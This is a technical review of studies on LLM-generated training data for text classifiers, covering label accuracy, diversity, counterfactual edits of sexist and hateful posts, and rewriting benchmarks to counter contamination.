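The researchers expected generated data to work worse for subjective tasks. To rank the tasks, they showed 54 crowd workers ten random pairs each and asked which task was more objective, meaning that clear features such as keywords determine the label, without personal interpretation. Workers rated news topics the most objective and ranked humour, sarcasm and irony among the six most subjective tasks.

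The table shows macro-F1 on real test data for BERT classifiers trained on equal amounts of real or generated text. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well a separate group of crowd workers agreed on the labels of individual texts.

| Task | Alpha | Real text | Generated, no examples | Generated, with real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.51 | 0.953 | 0.893 | 0.915 |
| Spam text messages | 0.27 | 0.972 | 0.938 | 0.943 |
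| Irony in tweets | 0.03 | 0.722 | 0.634 | 0.815 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 0.01 | 0.899 | 0.511 | 0.636 |
| Humour | 0.06 | 0.970 | 0.560 | 0.869 |

When the prompt contained no examples, classifiers trained on generated text scored 6 points lower on news topics and 41 points lower on humour than classifiers trained on real text. The average gap was about 5 points across the four most objective tasks and 27 across the six most subjective. Within eight of the ten tasks, classifiers trained on generated text also did better on texts whose labels people agreed on. Classifiers trained on real text showed the same tendency, but usually more weakly.

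Subjectivity is probably only part of the explanation. In the humour dataset, about seven workers judged each text, and on average 68% of them chose the majority label, compared with the 66% expected if each had tossed a coin. Yet a classifier trained on real examples reproduced the dataset's labels almost perfectly. The labels must therefore depend on something in the texts other than what these workers found funny, perhaps the style of the places the texts came from. The same may be true of the sarcasm dataset, since its headlines come from selected outlets, each with a house style that a classifier can learn.

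A generator can learn such conventions from examples, but not from the word "humorous" alone. Adding real examples to the prompt recovered three quarters of the loss on humour and cut the average loss on the six subjective tasks from 27 points to 11. The examples helped much less with sarcasm. On irony, the classifier trained on generated tweets beat the one trained on real tweets by 9 points, which Li, Zhu and colleagues attribute to the model's skill at creative writing.

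### Why variety cost label accuracy

Li, Zhu and colleagues also found that generated texts resembled one another more than real texts did, especially in the subjective tasks. One possible remedy is to make the generator's word choice less predictable. Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, measured how this affects the labels. They used text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model from 2022, to write at least 5,600 examples for each of eight tasks, including film-review sentiment, clickbait headlines and emotions in tweets.

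One method raises the temperature. A language model gives each possible next token i a score z_i and chooses it with probability

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T), summed over every token j,

where T is the temperature. If "great" scores 2 points higher than "odd", the model prefers it by about 790 to 1 at T = 0.3 and by about 5 to 1 at T = 1.3, the lowest and highest settings in the study.

The other method, logit suppression, counts the tokens generated so far and lowers the scores of the 100 most frequent. The penalty was 7.5 times a token's percentage share of the output, up to a maximum of 7.5. At a temperature of 1, a token that makes up 0.2% of the output gets a penalty of 1.5, which cuts its odds to about a fifth. A token that makes up 1% or more gets the full penalty, which divides its odds by about 1,800.

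Suppressing repeated words and sampling at a high temperature can both weaken the link between text and label. A model tends to repeat the words that express the class, so if suppression makes "great" and "loved" unlikely, a review requested as positive may come out lukewarm. A high temperature makes the model more likely to choose an unsuitable word and drift from the requested class. Chung and colleagues found that suppression increased variety but lowered label accuracy, and that high temperature did the same to a smaller degree. They measured label accuracy mostly with classifiers trained on real data, so the figures include those classifiers' errors.

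More varied text still made better training data. Each method produced better classifiers than T = 0.3 with no suppression, but using both was hardly better than a high temperature alone. The wrong labels seem to have cancelled the benefit of the extra variety. When Chung and colleagues corrected every label in the data made with both methods, classifier accuracy rose by 14.4 points. Correcting the labels also increased the gain from using both methods rather than neither, from 9.4 points to 17.8.

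Chung and colleagues simulated what they call human intervention. For each task, the most accurate available model corrected the labels. This was usually a classifier trained on the original human-labelled data, so the corrected labels reflected what it had learned from thousands of real examples. Human annotators would understand the texts better but might not reproduce the dataset's quirks, so their corrections could produce a gain larger or smaller than 14.4 points.

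In a cheaper version, the simulated annotator labelled only 90, 180 or 270 texts. Small classifiers trained on these labels then scored the remaining texts, and the final score for each class was

0.3 × (1 if the prompt requested this class, otherwise 0) + 0.7 × (the small classifier's confidence in this class).

Suppose the prompt requested a negative review and the small classifiers give "negative" 0.2 and "positive" 0.9. The final scores are 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44 for negative and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for positive, so the label changes to positive. A label changes only when the classifiers score another class more than 0.3/0.7 (about 0.43) higher than the requested one, which protects correct labels from a weak classifier. With 180 checked texts, classifiers trained on the most varied data outperformed GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt.

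Removing off-topic texts did not reliably help. One of the researchers read 360 generated texts per task and found that between none and 21% were outside the task or fit none of its labels. The rate was highest for emotions in tweets, but most tasks had few such texts. The researchers trained filters for the four tasks with at least five of them. Filtering sometimes improved label accuracy slightly but did not consistently improve classifier accuracy, possibly because the filters also removed useful borderline examples.

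### What a generator writes by default

A higher temperature varies the words, but the model may still write about the same subjects. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, asked ChatGPT for New York Times articles in 26 classes. For the class "federal budget", the three sample articles they print all open in Washington and report a newly passed or proposed US budget. The real articles in this class include one about Detroit's debts and another about the Postal Service's finances. Few people would expect either subject from the class name, which was the only information the generator had.

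A trained classifier estimated that 68% of the generated articles were set in North America and 0.7% in Africa. The generated articles contained about 20,600 different words, compared with 70,800 in the same number of real articles.

Yu and colleagues added randomly chosen attributes to each prompt to broaden the data. For news, these were a subtopic, a length, a writing style and a continent. ChatGPT suggested the attributes and their values, and the researchers selected the best. The table shows F1 scores on real test data for BERT classifiers and for ChatGPT when it classified the texts without examples.

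| Dataset | Classes | Real training text | Class name only | With attributes | ChatGPT as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 26 | 0.810 | 0.762 | 0.823 | 0.698 |
| Amazon reviews | 23 | 0.811 | 0.570 | 0.657 | 0.546 |
| Reddit | 45 | 0.834 | 0.538 | 0.631 | 0.567 |
| StackExchange | 50 | 0.633 | 0.413 | 0.474 | 0.438 |

Attributes added 6 to 9 points on every dataset. On the news data, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 2.0 improved the simple prompt's score by only about a point, so it could not replace attributes.

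Attributes can produce wrong labels. ChatGPT suggested "effect of trade tariffs on manufacturing companies" as a subtopic for the economy class, but an article on that subject could equally belong to international business. Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT check each subtopic against the five most similar classes and removed the ambiguous ones, which added 4 points on Amazon reviews and about 1 on news. Checking subtopics takes much less work than checking every text, because one ambiguous subtopic can affect many examples.

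The attributes made the data more varied but not more realistic. The real newspaper articles were mostly about North America, whereas the articles generated from attributed prompts were spread fairly evenly over six continents and included "federal budget" stories about Germany, Mexico and Japan. That spread can help a classifier separate the subject from the place, but it misrepresents the newspaper's coverage. Class balance partly explains the generated data's small win over real news data. The largest class in the real training set was 357 times the size of the smallest, while the generated set had equal classes and did best on the four rarest. On the other three datasets, real text stayed 15 to 20 points ahead.

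### Generated training data in 2025 and 2026

Some of the best recent results come from languages with little labelled data. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3 70B to write examples for sentiment, topic and intent classification in 11 languages, including Welsh, Telugu and Swahili. Each prompt drew on ten human-labelled examples, and the same model then reviewed its output. Smaller models that learned from as few as 50 generated texts classified better on average than Llama-3 70B. Classifiers fine-tuned on all the generated texts beat it by an average of 13 points in the low-resource languages and 5 to 6 points in English and German.

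The comparison somewhat favours the smaller models, because they benefited indirectly from the ten examples in the generation prompt, while Llama-3 70B classified without any. The researchers had also removed overlapping classes from the intent task, leaving ten clearly distinct ones that a generator was unlikely to confuse. In sentiment classification, which large models already do well, the fine-tuned classifiers never outperformed the generator.

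Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, found the same exception, sentiment, in 32 datasets covering eight languages. Simple classifiers trained on text from GPT-4 and two small open models matched or beat the open models' own answers on everything else, and beat GPT-4 at sorting voice commands into 18 subject areas. Combining text from all three models worked better than using text from any one, but the combined set was also three times as large, so it is uncertain whether mixing models helped.

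It is easier for a classifier trained on generated texts to outperform the model that generated them than to match a classifier trained on human data. In Pecher and colleagues' experiments, generated and human-labelled texts were about equally useful up to 100 examples. Beyond that, adding human texts kept improving the classifiers, while adding generated ones helped little. With 400 examples, the gap reached 10 points in the low- and medium-resource languages. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety in the generated texts, as Li, Zhu and colleagues did in 2023.

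Their results on English sarcasm fit the 2023 pattern less well. Classifiers trained on generated text beat Llama-3 70B by 12 F1 points and came within about 4 points of those trained on human text. The dataset was different from the 2023 headlines, and extra human examples hardly helped either, so the small gap may partly reflect how little any of the classifiers learned. Still, the result is evidence against predicting that generated data will fail just because a task is subjective.

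#### Does class structure matter more than variety?

*Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) compared 11 ways of doubling a training set of 5,000 real examples, using seven English datasets. The best method overall, EmbSMOTE, represents texts as points in a numerical space, picks a position between two examples of the same class, and returns the nearest real training text from that class. Because it only reuses existing texts, its labels are as good as the original ones.

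The table shows macro-F1 for four of the datasets. In CIEGAD, a model writes texts to fill gaps between clusters of real examples, then grades those texts. The generator was Llama-3.1 8B unless the table lists another model.

| Added training texts | Film reviews, 2 classes | Question types, 6 | Emotions, 13 | Emotions, 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.874 | 0.903 | 0.460 | 0.182 |
| Repeated real texts (EmbSMOTE) | 0.872 | 0.958 | 0.597 | 0.292 |
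| Real texts with extra punctuation (AEDA) | 0.871 | 0.954 | 0.596 | 0.284 |
| Paraphrases | 0.879 | 0.948 | 0.557 | 0.237 |
| New texts from the class name | 0.872 | 0.931 | 0.522 | 0.232 |
| CIEGAD | 0.869 | 0.955 | 0.521 | 0.229 |
| CIEGAD with Qwen3-8B | 0.867 | 0.946 | 0.545 | 0.281 |

The method made almost no difference on film reviews. Repeating real texts was clearly more useful than adding any of Llama-3.1 8B's texts on the emotion datasets, where some classes are rare. Texts written from the class name alone were two to four times as long as real ones and formed dense clusters away from them in the numerical space. The share of unique texts in the added data barely predicted how well the classifier did.

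Inoshita concludes that added examples must preserve the structure of the classes and that surface variety matters little. The scores fit this explanation but don't prove it, because nobody relabelled the generated texts to see how many belonged to the wrong class. Scores were also higher when the vocabulary was broader, so some kinds of variety seem to help. Much of the gain may also have come from longer training. Every classifier made three passes through its data, so those with twice as many texts took twice as many training steps. That would explain why texts with a few extra commas worked as well as EmbSMOTE. Training a classifier for six passes on the original 5,000 texts would have tested this.

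The safest conclusion is that, when thousands of real examples were available, adding a new text from a small model helped less than reusing a real one. With 1,000 or fewer examples on the 13-emotion task, CIEGAD scored slightly higher, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. It also sometimes recognised emotions with fewer than 20 training examples, on which EmbSMOTE scored zero. The choice of generator mattered more than Inoshita's conclusion suggests. Replacing Llama-3.1 8B with the newer Qwen3-8B closed most of the gap on the 28-emotion task, leaving no statistically significant difference from EmbSMOTE. The benchmark did not include a larger or commercial model.

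These results are consistent with Chung and colleagues' conclusion that variety helps little if the texts stop fitting their classes. They do not contradict Yu and colleagues, who started without real training text and so had no real examples to repeat.

#### How classifiers learn from generated examples

In September 2026, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, examined individual examples during training. After each of E passes through the data, they recorded the probability that the classifier gave to an example's stored label. Their measure of confidence is the average,

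confidence = (1/E) Σ p_e(r|x), summed over passes e = 1 to E.

They also measured how much this probability varied. Among examples with little variation, those with high confidence are easy to learn and those with low confidence are hard, possibly because their labels are wrong. Examples with large variation are ambiguous.

Lago and colleagues had open models from the Llama, Qwen, Olmo and Gemma families write film reviews on a five-point sentiment scale and tweets expressing one or more emotions. Most of the generated sets were easier to learn than the human-written ones. Changing the prompt had no consistent effect, even when it explicitly asked for ambiguous examples. Adding two real examples didn't consistently help either. This seems to conflict with the large gains Li, Zhu and colleagues got from examples in 2023, but they kept drawing new examples from a large pool, while Lago and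 colleagues used the same two throughout. The generated texts also still lacked variety. Lago and colleagues often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many texts as they needed to have enough left after removing near-duplicates.

The easy generated examples produced less accurate classifiers than human-written text did. On real film reviews, accuracy was 38% to 43%, depending on the generator, compared with 58% for classifiers trained on human-written text. On the emotion task, it was 26% to 41%, compared with 59%.

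One possible reason is that a generator can consistently produce text that doesn't match the human definition of a class. Suppose it writes mildly favourable reviews whenever the prompt asks for "neutral". A classifier trained on them will learn this rule quickly and with high confidence, then mislabel real reviews because human annotators defined "neutral" differently. A difference in style between generated and real reviews could also lower the scores. Having people label the generated reviews without seeing the intended labels would distinguish between these two explanations.

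## Edits meant to change the label

Unlike a paraphrase, which should keep the label, a counterfactual edit changes a text as little as possible so that a different label becomes correct. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, give an example from film reviews. "I thought this movie was very well put together" is positive, and replacing "well" with "haphazardly" makes it negative. Because the two sentences are otherwise identical, a classifier that relies only on the words they share will give both the same label and get one wrong.

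### People as editors

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit IMDB film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Some workers swapped adjectives, while others raised a rating from 3 stars to 8 or put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic. The researchers inspected every revised review and rejected about 2%, as spam or because the sentiment had not changed. Each revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

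A small neural network trained on the original reviews was correct on 79.3% of original test reviews but only 55.7% of revised ones. When trained on both kinds, it was correct on 81.7% of the original reviews and 92.0% of the revised ones. The network trained only on original reviews had relied partly on clues such as a film's genre, which happened to occur more often with one label in that data.

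Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommended such edits for test sets. A contrast set consists of slightly edited versions of one test text, usually with a different correct label. A classifier f passes only if it labels the original and every edited version correctly. With one edit per original, its consistency score over N pairs is

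consistency = (1/N) Σ 1(f(x) = y and f(x') = y'),

where x and y are the original text and label, and x' and y' the edited text and its label.

On IMDB, BERT labelled 93.8% of the original reviews and 84.2% of the expert-edited ones correctly. Its consistency, the share of pairs in which it labelled both reviews correctly, was 77.8%. Humans scored about 94% on both kinds of review, so the edited ones were not simply harder or badly labelled. BERT's consistency is about as low as its two accuracies allow (100 − 6.2 − 15.8 = 78.0), which means it almost never got both reviews in a pair wrong. When it made a mistake, it usually gave both reviews the same label, as a classifier would if it missed the edit.

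Gardner and colleagues advised against automating these edits, because a program that can edit a text so that its label changes usually must already be able to do the classification task. By 2023 chat models could do many such tasks, which made automation worth testing.

### Sexist and hateful posts edited by people and models

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human editors with three generators on two datasets. The sexism data contained 1,244 sexist and 1,610 non-sexist messages, and all edits went from sexist to non-sexist. The hate speech data contained 6,503 hateful and 5,759 non-hateful posts, with edits in both directions. The human edits came from two earlier projects, which used trained crowd workers for sexism and experts for hate speech. Both projects checked the edits and removed invalid ones.

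The first generator, Polyjuice, is a version of GPT-2 that makes general changes, such as negating a sentence or replacing words, without aiming for a particular label. The other two were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) and Flan-T5 Large, a much smaller open model. The researchers prompted both to reverse the label with as few changes as possible. They gave every edit from all three generators the opposite label without checking it, as a fully automatic process would.

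To find out how often this label was right, two of the researchers labelled 100 edits per generator and dataset, 600 in all, without seeing the originals. They agreed fairly well before discussing their differences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 for sexism and 0.76 for hate speech, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The edits failed, meaning the original label still applied, in 57% of cases for sexism and 70% for hate speech.

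ChatGPT's failure rates were 14% for sexism and 42% for hate speech, so the other two generators must have averaged about 79% and 84%, respectively. Each ChatGPT rate is based on 100 edits, so the true rates could be anywhere from 8% to 22% for sexism and from 33% to 52% for hate speech. The table also shows the average number of words or word pieces changed and the similarity in meaning between the original and the edit (1 is the maximum).

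| Editor | Failed, sexism | Failed, hate speech | Words changed, sexism | Words changed, hate speech | Similarity, sexism | Similarity, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.4 | 6.7 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 14% | 42% | 11.6 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Flan-T5 | 79% (with Polyjuice) | 84% (with Polyjuice) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Polyjuice | 79% (with Flan-T5) | 84% (with Flan-T5) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

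Sen and colleagues conclude that Flan-T5 and Polyjuice changed too little. But on the sexism data, people changed slightly fewer words than Flan-T5 did, so which words were changed must have mattered more than how many. One human editor made "Females should not commentate on sport" non-sexist by replacing "Females" with "AI". Flan-T5 replaced "more" with "less" in "Men are more willing to take risks than women", which still leaves a generalisation about men and women.

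ChatGPT tended to rewrite far more than necessary. It turned "I do not like female engineering teachers" into a statement that the writer had no preference for female or male ones, which changed the sentence's length and tone as well as its label. Large edits can still make good training data. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) found that deliberately loose edits sometimes improved sentiment classifiers more than human-written ones did. In a test pair, large edits are a drawback because a classifier might label both sentences correctly by relying on the polite tone, without detecting the sexism.

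ChatGPT also refused some requests to make a post hateful. The researchers removed responses containing the phrase "As a language model", but refusals with other wording stayed in the data, labelled as hate. Some of these came to light when Sen and colleagues measured how much each text helped a trained classifier predict its stored label:

information = log₂ p(label | text) − log₂ p(label | no text).

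With two equally common labels, the maximum is 1 bit. A negative value means the text pointed the classifier towards the other label. Four of the five hate speech edits with the lowest values were refusals. The lowest value was −4.4, which means the classifier gave the stored label a probability of about 2%.

This method cannot detect a wrong label that the classifier has learned to predict. The five hate speech edits with the highest values all came from ChatGPT and contained the word "filthy". One called the coronavirus "a filthy disease", and its stored label was also "hate", although the edit attacks no group of people. Researchers use counterfactual data to stop classifiers from relying on shortcuts, but ChatGPT's edits had introduced a new one, the word "filthy".

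### Which edits made classifiers more robust

Sen and colleagues trained RoBERTa classifiers on equal amounts of data. Edits made up half of the training texts for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. The researchers tested the classifiers on original posts from the same source, on three outside datasets for sexism and four for hate speech, and on HateCheck.

Averaged over the outside tests, human edits produced the best of these classifiers for hate speech, and a mixture of human and automatic edits produced the best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came fairly close, while those from Flan-T5 and Polyjuice did poorly. Experiments from 2021 indicate the size of the effect. Sen and colleagues trained BERT with and without human edits, using the same two sources and a set of film reviews, and tested each classifier on one outside dataset. The scores are macro-F1.

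| Task | Same source, originals only | Same source, with edits | Outside data, originals only | Outside data, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The comparison in *People Make Better Edits* does not fully support the paper's title. The human edits had passed a check and the automatic ones had not, so part of the human advantage may come from the checking. Training a classifier on only the ChatGPT edits that people had approved would separate the effect of checking from the effect of who made the edit.

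The mixture's success is surprising because many of its labels must have been wrong. If it contained edits from each source in proportion to the number available, about 43% of its sexism edits were still sexist, which would make about 11% of all the training labels wrong. As with the unfiltered hate speech paraphrases, good results on outside data do not show that the labels are correct. The reported significance tests compared the mixture with ChatGPT's edits but not with human edits alone, so its lead over human edits could be due to chance.

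### The reverse of label drift

In the notation of section one, a paraphrase T(x) keeps its label if g(T(x)) = g(x). For a counterfactual edit, the researcher stores a different label y' and needs g(T(x)) = y'. If the edit fails, the original label still applies, which would be correct for a paraphrase, but here it makes the stored label y' wrong. Label drift in a paraphrase also leaves a wrong label in the data.

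A model that tends to soften hateful posts can make errors when paraphrasing them, but it should be good at removing hate on request and bad at adding it. ChatGPT's results fit this pattern. It failed on 14% of the sexism edits, all of which were meant to remove sexism, and on 42% of the hate speech edits, nearly half of which were meant to add hate. If it also failed on 14% of the edits meant to remove hate, it must have failed on roughly three quarters of those meant to add it. The two datasets differ in other ways, though, so the direction of the edit may not explain the whole gap.

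### Ten pairs with three failed edits

Failed edits are especially damaging to a consistency score because one wrong label invalidates the whole pair. Suppose a test set has ten pairs, each with a sexist original and an edit labelled non-sexist, but three of the edits are still sexist. Classifier A classifies every text correctly. Classifier B classifies both texts correctly in six of the seven valid pairs. In the three invalid pairs, it recognises the originals as sexist but misses the sexism in two of the edits.

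| Classifier | Consistency with stored labels | Consistency with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

B appears to be the better classifier because two of its mistakes match wrong labels. Ordinary accuracy falls less, since A matches 17 of the 20 stored labels, or 85%. If a share f of the edits fail, a perfect classifier has an accuracy of 1 − f/2 and a consistency of 1 − f. At ChatGPT's failure rate for hate speech, these would be 0.79 and 0.58.

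Contrast sets with several edits per original are even more likely to contain a failed edit. If each of three edits independently has a 14% chance of failing, all three succeed only 0.86³ = 64% of the time, so a perfect classifier would fail more than a third of the sets.

### Label changes in newer models' edits

Recent studies use "label flip" in two senses. When researchers build labelled data, an edit must change the correct label. In research on explaining a model's decisions, an edit only has to change the model's prediction, even if a human reader would keep the old label.

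*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether edits changed a text's correct label. Five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, edited texts using two prompting methods. Ninety native English speakers labelled 45 edits for each combination of model, method and dataset. AG News contains news articles on four topics, and SNLI contains pairs of sentences labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The table shows the range of flip rates across models and methods, according to people and automatic judges.

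| Dataset | Flipped, according to people | Flipped, according to automatic judges |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 42–73% | 62–98% |
| AG News | 62–87% | 13–71% |
| SNLI | 100% | 42–91% |

Larger models were not consistently better judges. Even the best judge differed from people by about 23 points on average. Classifiers trained on the dataset, such as BERT, were among the least reliable judges.

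The human figures also need caution. Any label other than the original counted as a flip, even if it was not the target label. Random answers would therefore give flip rates of 50% on film reviews and 75% on news, and the human averages were 58% and 75%. The annotators agreed well above chance (kappa 0.55), so they were not just guessing. But 100% on all ten sets of SNLI edits is hard to believe, and Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords influenced people's answers.

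Some edits fit no label well. In one edit meant to turn a baseball report into business news, Llama 3 70B added stock-market terms. In the edited text, the Arizona Diamondbacks ended "a nine-game losing streak in the stock market" but still beat the New York Mets 2–0. One judge model alternated between sport and business before choosing business.

Repeated attempts increase the flip rate. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a BERT classifier labels each edit, and the generator tries again with feedback until BERT predicts the target label or the attempts run out. The table compares a single prompt with repeated attempts guided by feedback that the generator, Qwen3-32B, writes itself.

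| Dataset | Flipped, single prompt | Flipped, with feedback | Similarity, single prompt | Similarity, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 68% | 98% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| AG News | 16% | 73% | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| SNLI, second sentence edited | 52% | 75% | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The higher flip rate required hardly any more change in meaning on film reviews, but the edits became much larger on news, though some of that is unavoidable when the topic has to change. As with classifier filtering, the process also accepts texts that BERT misclassifies, so the flip rate overstates how often the correct label changed. Adding the edits to training data still improved accuracy on human-edited test sets, which suggests that many of them were valid.

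Commercial models have also struggled to make edits that are both successful and small. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on short descriptions of people and houses. Each description had only two to four features, so the researchers could calculate the smallest edit that would change a model's prediction. With no limit on size, o3 always succeeded, but often by making extreme changes. Asked to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest allowed house 46% of the time. When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, o3 succeeded only about 40% of the time. On income prediction, the seven models' average success rate fell from 97% with no size limit to 36% when asked for the smallest change.

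Larger models do better on ordinary text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models edit film reviews to reverse the models' own predictions. With the basic prompt, the success rate rose from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 82% for the largest, and from 17% to 94% for Qwen. The largest models' edits also stayed close to the originals. These results need not contradict those of Mayne and colleagues, because a film review contains obvious words to change, whereas in their task a model has to guess the exact price or age at which its prediction would switch.

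The same model wrote and classified each edit, so an edit it misclassified could still count as a success. Between 44% and 61% of the changes made by the largest Llama and Qwen models fell within passages that human annotators had marked as evidence for the review's label. People did not label the edited texts in *iFlip* or in the study by Kalyvas and colleagues, so the higher flip rates in those two papers are not directly comparable with ChatGPT's human-checked results from 2023.

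## Rewriting public benchmarks that models may have memorised

Test items in a model's training data inflate its score, a problem called contamination. Evaluators counter it by rewording benchmark questions and keeping the answers. A multiple-choice answer is a label, because it assigns a question to one of a few options, so this remedy also assumes that labels stay correct after rewriting.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) considers contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. Developers search their training data for benchmark items, but they mostly look for matching text. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, the developers scanned all the training data against 208 benchmarks and removed close matches for the 18 on which they report results. They acknowledge that the scan cannot find paraphrased or translated items. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*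 (2026) adds that fragments of solutions and online discussions of a question can remain after exact copies are removed.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats a paraphrased test item in the training data as direct contamination. It cites a 2023 experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level. If a model can learn a test from paraphrases, a model that has memorised the original may well be able to answer the paraphrases, so rewriting a benchmark may not solve the problem.

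The main alternative to rewriting a benchmark is to write new questions by hand. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one example, GSM1k, a new counterpart to the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Writing questions by hand is expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPQA, a set of 448 expert-written questions, at more than $120,000.

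### Film reviews and news articles

*CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) rewrote 20 benchmarks, including three text classification sets: the SST-2 and IMDB film reviews and the AG News articles. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 paraphrased and back-translated each text, then checked which versions kept the original meaning. From those, the researchers chose the version with the lowest automatic similarity score to the original. If a rewrite failed the check, they used the original text.

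The researchers imitated contamination by putting a test text and its label in the prompt as an example. They then asked text-davinci-003 to classify either the same text or its rewrite. In the uncontaminated condition, the example was a different text. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Uncontaminated, original text | Contaminated, original text | Contaminated, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
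| SST-2 | 80.0 | 90.7 | 78.0 |
| IMDB | 89.0 | 95.7 | 85.3 |
| AG News | 40.7 | 53.7 | 53.0 |

The researchers conclude that the rewritten tests measure the model's genuine ability. On film reviews, however, the scores fell slightly below the uncontaminated level, and removing an unfair advantage cannot explain a drop below that level. Rewriting may have changed the sentiment of some reviews or made them harder to classify. The gap could also be due to chance, since the percentages fit samples of 300 texts, which would give each score a margin of error of about 4 points. On AG News, rewriting removed almost none of the advantage. But the model scored only 54% even with the correct answer in its prompt, so something else, perhaps the format of its answers, must have kept its score low.

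The automatic check rated 100% of the final texts equivalent to the originals, but this was guaranteed because the researchers had replaced every rewrite that failed it. The researchers also report that people found the rewritten set almost equivalent in meaning. Almost equivalent may not be enough for a film review, since a slightly less favourable verdict can turn a clearly positive text into one on which readers disagree.

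### Fidelity and contamination resistance

Average scores cannot show whether a rewritten test still measures the same thing, so Sun and colleagues compared results question by question. Let D be the original benchmark and D' the rewritten one. M is a model that has never seen D, and M* is the same model after training on D. R(M, D) lists M's marks on D, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The distance between two lists x and y of n marks is the share of questions on which they differ:

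H(x, y) = (1/n) Σ 1(x_i ≠ y_i), summed over every question i.

The two measures are

fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D')),

contamination resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D'), R(M*, D')).

Fidelity is high if an uncontaminated model gets the same questions right before and after rewriting. Resistance to contamination is high if training the model on the original questions hardly changes its scores on the rewritten ones.

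Suppose an uncontaminated model answers questions 1, 2 and 3 of a five-question benchmark correctly before the questions are rewritten, and questions 3, 4 and 5 afterwards. Its accuracy is 60% both times, but its marks change from (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 1, 1). Four of the five marks differ, so fidelity is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

A benchmark can easily score well on fidelity or resistance alone. An unchanged benchmark has a fidelity of 1 but may have poor resistance. Replacing mathematics questions with history questions would probably give high resistance but low fidelity.

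### Ten models trained on the test

Sun and colleagues began with 14 open models and kept the ten that passed three contamination checks. The ten models had 3 to 34 billion parameters and dated from 2023 and 2024. The five benchmarks were ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GSM8K and RepliQA (questions about invented people and places). The first three are multiple-choice.

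The researchers then contaminated each model by fine-tuning it on the benchmark. In the intensive version, they trained it on the benchmark alone for three passes. In the mild version, they trained it for one pass on three copies of the benchmark mixed with 20,000 unrelated examples. Each question therefore appeared three times in training in both versions.

GPT-4o produced the rewrites using 20 strategies, 16 of which were meant to preserve the meaning. ITD, for example, adds a short background scenario and rewords the question and the options. MPA also adds a wrong option and changes the order. For the four strategies that change the meaning, GPT-4o wrote a related question and supplied its own answer, which comes close to generating a new test. The table shows average results for the ten models after intensive contamination.

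| Strategy | Fidelity, ARC | Resistance, ARC | Fidelity, MMLU | Resistance, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 1.000 | 0.870 | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| New sentence structure | 0.899 | 0.897 | 0.910 | 0.858 |
| Back-translation | 0.885 | 0.896 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| ITD | 0.846 | 0.917 | 0.836 | 0.877 |
| MPA | 0.719 | 0.912 | 0.686 | 0.889 |
| New question in a similar style | 0.763 | 0.941 | 0.696 | 0.893 |
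| New question about basic facts | 0.766 | 0.976 | 0.655 | 0.965 |

Paraphrasing and back-translation preserved most of the original results but offered little protection against contamination. Changing the sentence structure raised resistance on MMLU by less than a point. Strategies that changed the meaning gave much better protection, but around a quarter to a third of the marks changed even for uncontaminated models. No strategy scored well on both preserving results and resisting contamination.

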